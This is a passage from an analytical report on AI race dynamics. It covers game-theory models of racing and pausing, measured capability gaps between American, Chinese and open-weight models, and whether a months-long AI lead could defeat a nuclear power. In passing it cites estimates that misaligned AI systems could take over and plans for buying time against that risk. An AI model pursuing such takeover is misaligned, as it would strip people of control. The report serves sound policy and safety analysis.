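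A small lead makes this arrangement easier. By the same formulas, the leader in the example prefers waiting to racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29, because a company that is further ahead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. However, the arrangement fails if the companies start too far above the threshold, because the wait for safety to catch up would be long and dangerous, so they race instead.

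Pacing also fails if a company can hide its progress long enough to build a big lead. Companies often have better systems in-house than the ones they sell. With the 40 and 30 per cent figures above, and future profits discounted at 15 per cent a year, the longest delay in revealing new systems that still allows pacing to work is about eight months if the hazard rate is 6 per cent a year, and more than three years if it is 10 per cent. At exactly 5 per cent, any delay makes pacing fail. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research.

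In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never start again, and the outcome depends on trust as well as secrecy. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they always stop by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. But if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each company thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. Faster detection can also backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each company then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

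The companies in both models care only about their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

### Two states near parity

States care about more than profits, and they also fear domination by a rival. Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that each choose once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. They assumed a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused. The 15 per cent is a judgement, based partly on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave disasters on this scale at least a 10 per cent chance.

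The result depends mainly on the lead in capability and on C, which measures how bad it would be to lose control of the AI. In a winner-take-all race, a C of 2 means that losing control is worse than losing the race by twice the difference between winning and losing it. The table applies the paper's formulas to such a race, with the uncertainty σ set at 0.1.

| Leader's lead in capability | A joint pause is stable if C is above | A joint race is stable if C is below |
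|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | Never |

Four situations are possible. If level rivals have a C of 1, both race. If C is 10, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. If C is 3, both racing and both pausing are stable, and which one happens depends on trust. The fourth situation arises only when one rival is clearly ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and a C of 2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because that is its only real chance of winning.

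Roussel and colleagues conclude that mutual racing dominates near parity, but the results in the table are more mixed. Level rivals can end up racing even when they think losing control would be several times worse than defeat, but they can also keep a joint pause more easily than unequal rivals can. The worst case is a small lead. When the leader is ahead by about 0.13, racing is the only stable outcome for any C up to 3.1, compared with 1.6 for exact equals. Racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so a follower that is 0.13 behind can overtake a leader that pauses. This tempts the follower to race and makes it unsafe for the leader to pause.

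Making victory less valuable makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If the loser gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, level rivals can sustain a pause at any C above 0.8. However, a state that pauses in this model can still win, so the "pause" is closer to an agreement to build superintelligence with full precautions than to a ban. Inspectors would probably find such an agreement harder to check than a ban.

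### If the rival will go ahead anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the much bleaker conclusion that rivals may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it. In the model, two states can each deploy, the winner takes everything, and a failure ruins both. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, ruin is a loss of 1,000 for each state, and the chance of failure is 15 per cent. A state that deploys can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 − 10, or −75. A state that lets its rival deploy can expect −0.15 × 1,000, or −150. So each state deploys at an expected loss, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

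The expected loss from ruin, 150, appears in both sums, so it cancels out when the state compares them. The state deploys first whenever the prize is worth more than about 12, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 188. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin were 2,000, the region would stretch from 12 to 365, because in this model a worse disaster raises the break-even prize without making anyone more careful.

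A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it estimated the rival's chance of failure at 20 per cent instead of 15, its expected loss from waiting would rise by 50, and it would deploy even if winning were worth nothing.

This all assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the state doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival would also hold back with probability q, and that both states get nothing if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −150(1 − q), which is better than −75 if q is above one half. If ruin means a loss of 2,000, waiting is better if q is above one quarter. So when mutual restraint is possible, a worse disaster makes it easier to achieve, which is the opposite of Tan's result. Tan contrasts his model with one by researchers at the RAND Corporation, in which restraint can be stable because the states choose before the race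 starts. His model applies to a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

Tan's main remedies are to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system and to share the prize. In the example, if the follower were sure of about 48 per cent of the prize, deployment would wait until it was worthwhile for the two states combined. Monitoring would also help when the follower is far behind, because the leader could see this and take its time. But Tan warns that a follower that sees the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

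### What a common speed limit would change

Gan tried to estimate the benefit of slowing down together. His model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, danger comes from using powerful systems and from training new ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

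When three labs race, they put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. The period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that would be best for them as a group, they would put in only 0.06 per cent. The period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 per cent. It would fall to about 4 per cent if every lab also raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent.

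These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed many of the other inputs. When he started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduced it to 3.8 per cent. The result depends most on whether time makes AI safer. If labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and in the model even a common rule would not slow them.

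The labs race because each one weighs delay differently from the group. For the group, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates) by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the benefits of AI a month later. A single lab would delay only if the reduction were at least 8.3 points. Counting only a third of the hazard it creates adds 0.5 points to the group's 0.25, and the risk of losing the prize to a rival adds 7.5.

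| Arrangement among the three labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One lab keeps to the common rule and the others race | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety, with no speed limit | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 47% |
| Common rule | 6% |

When only one lab holds back, the effect is about a quarter of the common rule's. Its rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, but they keep racing each other. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

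Audits without speed limits have a similar weakness. The White House Accord of September 2026, for example, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. When Gan required every lab in a model to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the labs raised the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which cancelled part of the benefit. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because its labs earn nothing from customers during the race and can stop serving them without losing money. A real company that did this would lose its income.

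In theory, full openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Openness could therefore end the race between American labs while helping Chinese labs catch up.

### How long a pause could last

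When a shared rule holds AI back for years, the temptation to break it grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how growth in computing power would affect a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start.

If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But its stock of chips keeps growing, so it could catch up faster if it started cheating later. It would need 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

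Inspections can deter the follower from cheating even if they might miss it. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If getting caught leads to an open race, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. After almost 19 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving its cost would extend the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement.

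The more equal the rivals are, the less time they have to respond to cheating. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. With the example's costs, an agreement needs that time to be at least 6.9 months, so this one could not start. Equality makes agreement harder here because a cheat can get in front sooner, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps because a leader that is barely ahead gives up little by waiting.

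Gan's figures may overstate the danger from cheating, because he treats losing the lead, even temporarily, as a strategic defeat. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that observes the full three-year pause. The follower then slows down because it has nobody left to copy, and the leader still finishes first. Cheating would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead to stop the leader from resuming.

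### A lead as time for safety work

A developer that doubts its rivals will ever agree to slow down could instead get well ahead and then use the lead to make time for safety. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a responsible AI company to scale up aggressively until AI starts to speed up AI research substantially. After that, the company might turn to safer automated research or a long coordinated pause. Like Aschenbrenner's argument for speed, this plan fails if rivals speed up too, and every company can consider itself the responsible one.

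In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts plans by how much time they provide for safety work. He allows about ten years under a strong international agreement, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a single company has to rely on its own lead. Early in 2026 he put the overall chance that AI systems with the wrong goals will take over at around 40 per cent. He thought it would be perhaps 20 per cent if Anthropic were three months ahead, which he called an optimistic case. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a well-spent lead of two or three years, but he gave no figure. These are one expert's judgements, and they don't separate the effect of the extra months from the effect of which company is in front.

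Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much each month of pausing might reduce the risk. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if a single developer pauses at the start of the dangerous period, continues its usual safety research, and then resumes at full speed. The figures for no pause and a 12-month pause are inputs to the model. The others follow from his formula, which assumes that computing power doesn't grow during the pause.

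| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% |
| 3 months | 66% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 18% |

On these assumptions, a small lead is dangerous because it gives little time, but the danger falls gradually as the lead grows, with no threshold at which it becomes safe. Each extra month removes about 8 per cent of the remaining hazard. A one-month lead is only slightly better than none, and even six months leaves the risk above one half. If safety researchers need a particular breakthrough, the risk would fall less smoothly, since a lead that ended a week before the breakthrough would have helped very little.

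A leader may also be able to pause for longer than its lead. In Gan's two-country scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29 per cent, and the same pause by both countries reduces it to 27 per cent. So the follower's cooperation adds little in the first year. It matters after that, because the leader can't pause alone for longer without losing its place, while a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 per cent.

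But these low figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes safely, for example because it can then protect the world from the follower's AI. If the follower still completes its less careful programme, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent, almost as high as with no pause. In this scenario, a long lead or a long pause helps little unless the follower also makes its AI safe or the leader can stop that AI from causing a disaster.

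Leads can also be less useful than they look. Greenblatt notes that a country with more computing power could match what its rival uses to advance capabilities and put the rest into safety. But he expects progress to be so fast once AI automates research that cutting the computing power for capabilities by a factor of five or ten might not delay them much. A rival can also erase the lead in a day by stealing the leader's model, and he thinks current security is too weak to stop the most capable thieves.

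The case for a common slowdown is strongest when rivals are nearly level, since neither has enough of a lead to make AI safe alone. A common slowdown doesn't require anyone to win first, and it can last longer than any lead either side is likely to get. But it needs monitoring that works within months, and rivals would have to set this up before they knew whether they could trust each other. A developer that was a year ahead could stop first and see whether its rival followed, but one that was only a month ahead would probably need inspectors in place before it stopped.

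## How large are leads in AI, and do they last?

The further ahead an AI developer is, the longer it can slow down without being overtaken. In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, and the top American laboratories were nearly level. These figures come from tests of released models, so they don't cover unreleased ones.

Testers measure such leads with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They combine a model's results into one score and look up when the leading model first reached that score. Some testers compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model runs only on computers that its owner controls. The two comparisons overlap, since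 most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Gaps between released models

The main estimates come from three sources. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress and lists its findings on open models in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent figures are from Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

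| Comparison | Tester | Period | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American | Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open models behind closed | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open models behind closed, hacking only | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
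| Best open model (Chinese) behind closed | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two that were not public. It then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. So GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. The two models were level on one mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the hacking tasks and DeepSeek V4 an estimated 32 per cent.

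*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figures are probably more accurate, because developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

The size of a lead also depends on how the months are counted. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or eight points on Epoch's index. But the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Epoch's figure is probably lower than seven months partly because it counts a statistical tie as catching up.

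Raschka instead looks for the first closed model that matched or beat the open model's score. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models improve in jumps and rarely have equal scores, so comparing a follower with the nearest model above or below it biases the estimated gap. Raschka uses the nearest model above, which makes the gap look shorter.

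A follower's lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. If Moonshot released a model every 90 days and each one started 64 days behind, its lag would rise from 64 to 154 days and fall back with each release, even though neither side was gaining on the other.

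### Rankings that change within weeks

Kimi K3, the model before K3.1, shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. In July 2026, shortly after its release, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models in the meantime, and when many models have similar scores, a small difference can move a model several places.

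Kimi K3 ranked third overall in July, but a joint assessment by British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the leading models at hacking. It scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The newsletter Interconnects warns that an average over many tests can hide a large gap on one of them, and for a government worried about cyberattacks, the gap in hacking matters more than the overall average.

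Leads among the top American laboratories are smaller still. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index when set to use as much computing power as possible on each question. At the next setting down, the leaders tied at 62 points, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In Anthropic's own results, a Google model was ahead on one test of office automation. With leads this small, which model comes first depends on the test and on how much computing power the user pays for.

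### Hidden models and scarce chips

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Suppose that American laboratories wait four months to release a new model and Chinese laboratories wait one. A measured gap of three months would then be a real gap of six. If the Chinese laboratories waited longer than the American ones, the real gap would be shorter than the measured one. Outsiders don't know these delays, so the error could be as large as the measured lead.

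The tests also don't measure leads in deployed stock, meaning how many copies of a model each side can run. Many people who can download a leading model don't have the hardware to run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of at least 64 specialized chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the best of all, and the best that fits on a single chip scores about 23 points below.

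Computing power is also the clearest American advantage over China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the extra power can't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips and memory. If both countries had equally good models but one had five times as many suitable chips, that country could put five times as many AI workers on a problem without being ahead in time.

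### How followers catch up

Followers learn from published research and from people who change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments, so hiring probably helps them less than cases like these suggest.

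Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it aggressively to extract capabilities from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy.

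But people may overstate how much distillation helps followers. AI companies increasingly train models by having them practise in simulated workplaces, such as an office or software project. According to Interconnects, the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments of this kind, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If so, followers would still make progress without distillation, but more slowly.

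Followers could also steal a model's weights. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI laboratories assume China has probably penetrated the laboratories already. His claim is second-hand, and he named no particular theft. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would not learn from the weights alone how to build the next one. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but its first bomb still came four years after the American one.

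### Diminishing returns to computing power

Richer developers may also get less and less for their money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a standard formula for how training improves a language model:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is the number of calculations used in training. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove.

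Suppose two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps the same budget, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The paper's formulas then give these results.

| Years after the start | Big developer's budget, relative to the small one's | Lead in time | Gap in loss |
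|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 6 months | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 17 months | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 29 months | 0.18 |
| 10 | About 340,000 times | 58 months | 0.09 |

The big developer's lead in time keeps growing, but its lead in predicting text peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. By the tenth year the developer is almost five years ahead, but its model is only slightly better at predicting text.

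A small gap in loss can still be a large gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which is a tiny share of all text but can be predicted only by a model that has learned the rules. They also doubt that their result holds in contests, where a slightly better player may win nearly every time, or for models that learn by trial and error. Learning by trial and error is now a large part of AI development. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026.

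### What faster progress does to a lead

The faster capability doubles, the larger the lead in capability that a given lead in time produces. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every 12 months, 4 times if it doubles every three months and 64 times if it doubles every month.

The evaluation group METR rates AI models by the longest task they can finish in half of their attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Mozilla's calculations in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

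Mozilla also calculated that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and such forecasts are fragile. Jamie Dborin forecast in the post *Prediction* that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

Growth might also speed up. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. If the follower takes the same path L months later, the leader is 1 + L/(T − t) times as capable.

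| Months until the leader's limit date | Time to the leader's next doubling | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 months | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 3 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 3 times |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 7 times |

No real quantity grows without limit, so the formula must fail before the limit date. A shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments might stop the growth, and the leader's advantage would then stop growing too.

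AI that speeds up AI research could produce growth like this, but its effect on the lead depends on who can use it. Suppose laboratory B is six months behind laboratory A, and A builds an AI that doubles the speed of its research. If A keeps the AI secret, B's research doubles in speed only six months later, when B reaches the level A is at now. In those six months, A makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the gap in capability doubles, although B is still six months behind. If A instead sells the AI to everyone immediately, both laboratories speed up and B covers the original gap in three months.

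### Could a few months match thirty years?

In a 2019 article for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. In his main example, the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He assumed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in those earlier periods.

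Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could keep its lead by using everyone else's published ideas while hiding its own. He also thought spying would speed up less than research. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

The historical comparison is shaky, because a Germany sent back to 1910 would have lost the foreign trade that supplied much of its fuel and raw materials. No country actually got 30 years ahead, either. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy. But a company that hides its inventions gives up the income from selling them, and competitors that do sell may outspend it.

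Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 36 secret ideas and its rivals gain one a month, the rivals need three years to catch up. If AI lets them gain ten a month, they need less than four months, and the leader would need 360 secret ideas to still be three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

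Kokotajlo still thought that shorter leads matter more when progress is faster, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably get far enough ahead. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast he had started from, agreed that a major country might pull away from the others but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of its own government by lobbying instead of fighting it.

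The corrected argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Faster progress mostly shortens the lead if 90 per cent of the leader's progress comes from research that everyone can use, but it lets the leader pull away if the leader's private AI does most of its research.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step and with more training by trial and error, so it does not show that AI was doing the research.

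In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI suggested the measure as a way to track and pace AI progress. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses the record to calculate that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard formulas like the one in *Meek Models* predict a slowdown. If the faster fall continues, diminishing returns will do less to help poorer developers catch up. But the record covers only OpenAI's models, tested on OpenAI's own code, and better data, more computing power or AI researchers could each have caused the change.

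The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, thinks the feedback has begun. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. If only that laboratory has the speed-up, its lead in capability should grow, but the estimate doesn't show whether its rivals have it too.

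Google DeepMind has given different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research. In October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

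Both statements could be true. If research problems are getting harder, AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress only keeps its old pace. The October statement is still better evidence about speed, because it rests on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement in an interview. Together, the October statement and METR's calculation suggest that AI is helping, but that its effect on the overall pace differs between laboratories or is still too new to measure well.

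Released models don't yet show the leaders pulling away. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer of 2026, and its successor was 64 days behind in November. But if progress sped up in between, a 64-day gap in November could represent as much capability as a 95-day gap in the summer. And a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research could build a large lead before it showed up in any public test.

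## Could an AI lead of months overpower a nuclear-armed rival?

Suppose one country's AI does pull about six months ahead of its rival's, and the country keeps control of it. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the leading country still needs a way to stop them from destroying its cities, and needs it before the rival catches up.

James Fearon thinks an AI lead of months is very unlikely to let a country overpower a nuclear-armed rival. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons transformed war because a country can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet it can't safely invade and has had no noticeable success in stopping North Korea from developing nuclear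 weapons. A country leading in AI would still need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

### Cyberattack

Hacking would be the quickest way to overpower the rival, because the leader wouldn't need a new factory and could run thousands of copies of an AI hacker on computers it already owned. The leader would need a way into the systems that carry launch orders, or into the weapons themselves.

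Fearon expects the damage to be temporary. The rival would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to quickly bomb it or overthrow its government. Damage to the weapons might last longer. Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, even though their network had no internet connection, but Iran soon replaced them.

A rival that feared such an attack could isolate its nuclear command system more strictly from outside networks, encrypt its messages and check them against random codes printed on paper. It could take some of these steps within days. But some submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio, and Stuxnet showed that isolated systems can still be infected. A leader might also plant its software before anyone knew what its AI could do, which would leave the rival no time to respond.

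Cyberattack is therefore the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter. But the leader could never fully rehearse the attack, and a single submarine crew whose missiles still worked could destroy several of the leader's cities. Fearon points out that if both sides can hack each other, neither can be sure that its own forces will work, which makes starting a war riskier.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

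The sensors Aschenbrenner describes would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher at once, and other weapons would have to destroy them all before any could fire. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
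| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The results in the table depend on the assumption that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. If one AI breakthrough exposed the whole force, the chance of total success could be much higher, but one fault in a shared sensor network could save most of the launchers. The attacker could not find out which was more likely without attacking.

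Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who doubts that any computer could combine the readings of so many sensors reliably enough. The rival can make the task harder with decoys. If it has 100 launchers and builds nine convincing dummies for each, the attacker has to hit 1,000 targets instead of 100.

A better AI might design the sensors in a week, but someone would still have to manufacture them and place them in the oceans, in orbit and near the rival's bases. In the 1950s the United States took about a year and a half to get from its first hydrogen device to practical weapons. AI-run factories might be faster, but the rival can make its first responses within days or weeks using forces it already has. It can send more submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers and keep some bombers in the air. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if sensors could reliably find submarines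 in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines can't follow.

### Missile defence

A missile defence would need many interceptors, radars and satellites, and the rival would probably see much of this being put in place. The defence would also have to work almost perfectly. If the rival fires 300 warheads and the defence stops 99 per cent, three still get through.

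The rival could add missiles and decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could even smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

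He considers the disarming strike and the defence mostly separately, but a leader could combine them. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the 300 warheads, 15 would remain. If the defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none got through. That is still a terrible gamble, but the odds are much better than with either method alone.

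### Drones and unknown weapons

Aschenbrenner's other idea was to disable nuclear weapons with billions of tiny drones. Writers at the research institute LawAI warn that a country able to do this could soon be the only one with nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute or annex territory. They are unsure whether the drone idea would work.

Making the drones would take time even if the design were perfect. A country that started at a million a month and doubled its output every three months would need almost two years to make a billion. If output doubled every month, it would need about nine and a half months. The leader would also have to get the drones close to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia by truck and damaged several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The operation did not damage Russia's missiles or submarines, and President Zelensky said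 it had taken more than 18 months to prepare.

Guards, shelters and jamming would help the rival, which could also build its own drones. If the United States were the leader, China might build more drones than the leader did. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, told the Carnegie Endowment that China was best placed to win at "turning bits into atoms", meaning using AI in physical things.

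A country could still win a limited war with drones and better targeting. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it adopted drones early, and Fearon thinks AI might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI leader could gain a good deal from such wars even if it couldn't conquer a nuclear power.

Some people expect AI to invent weapons nobody has thought of. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that defeats every enemy system, and repeats a comparison between the owner of superintelligence and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out that Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies and took about two years to win, that smallpox killed many of his opponents, and that the Aztecs could not strike Spain.

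Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is nothing left to discuss, because no policy could protect against it. He suggests some limits. An AI can't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by privately tossing a coin. It also can't turn a brilliant design into a working force without thousands of decisions by people and organizations that want different things.

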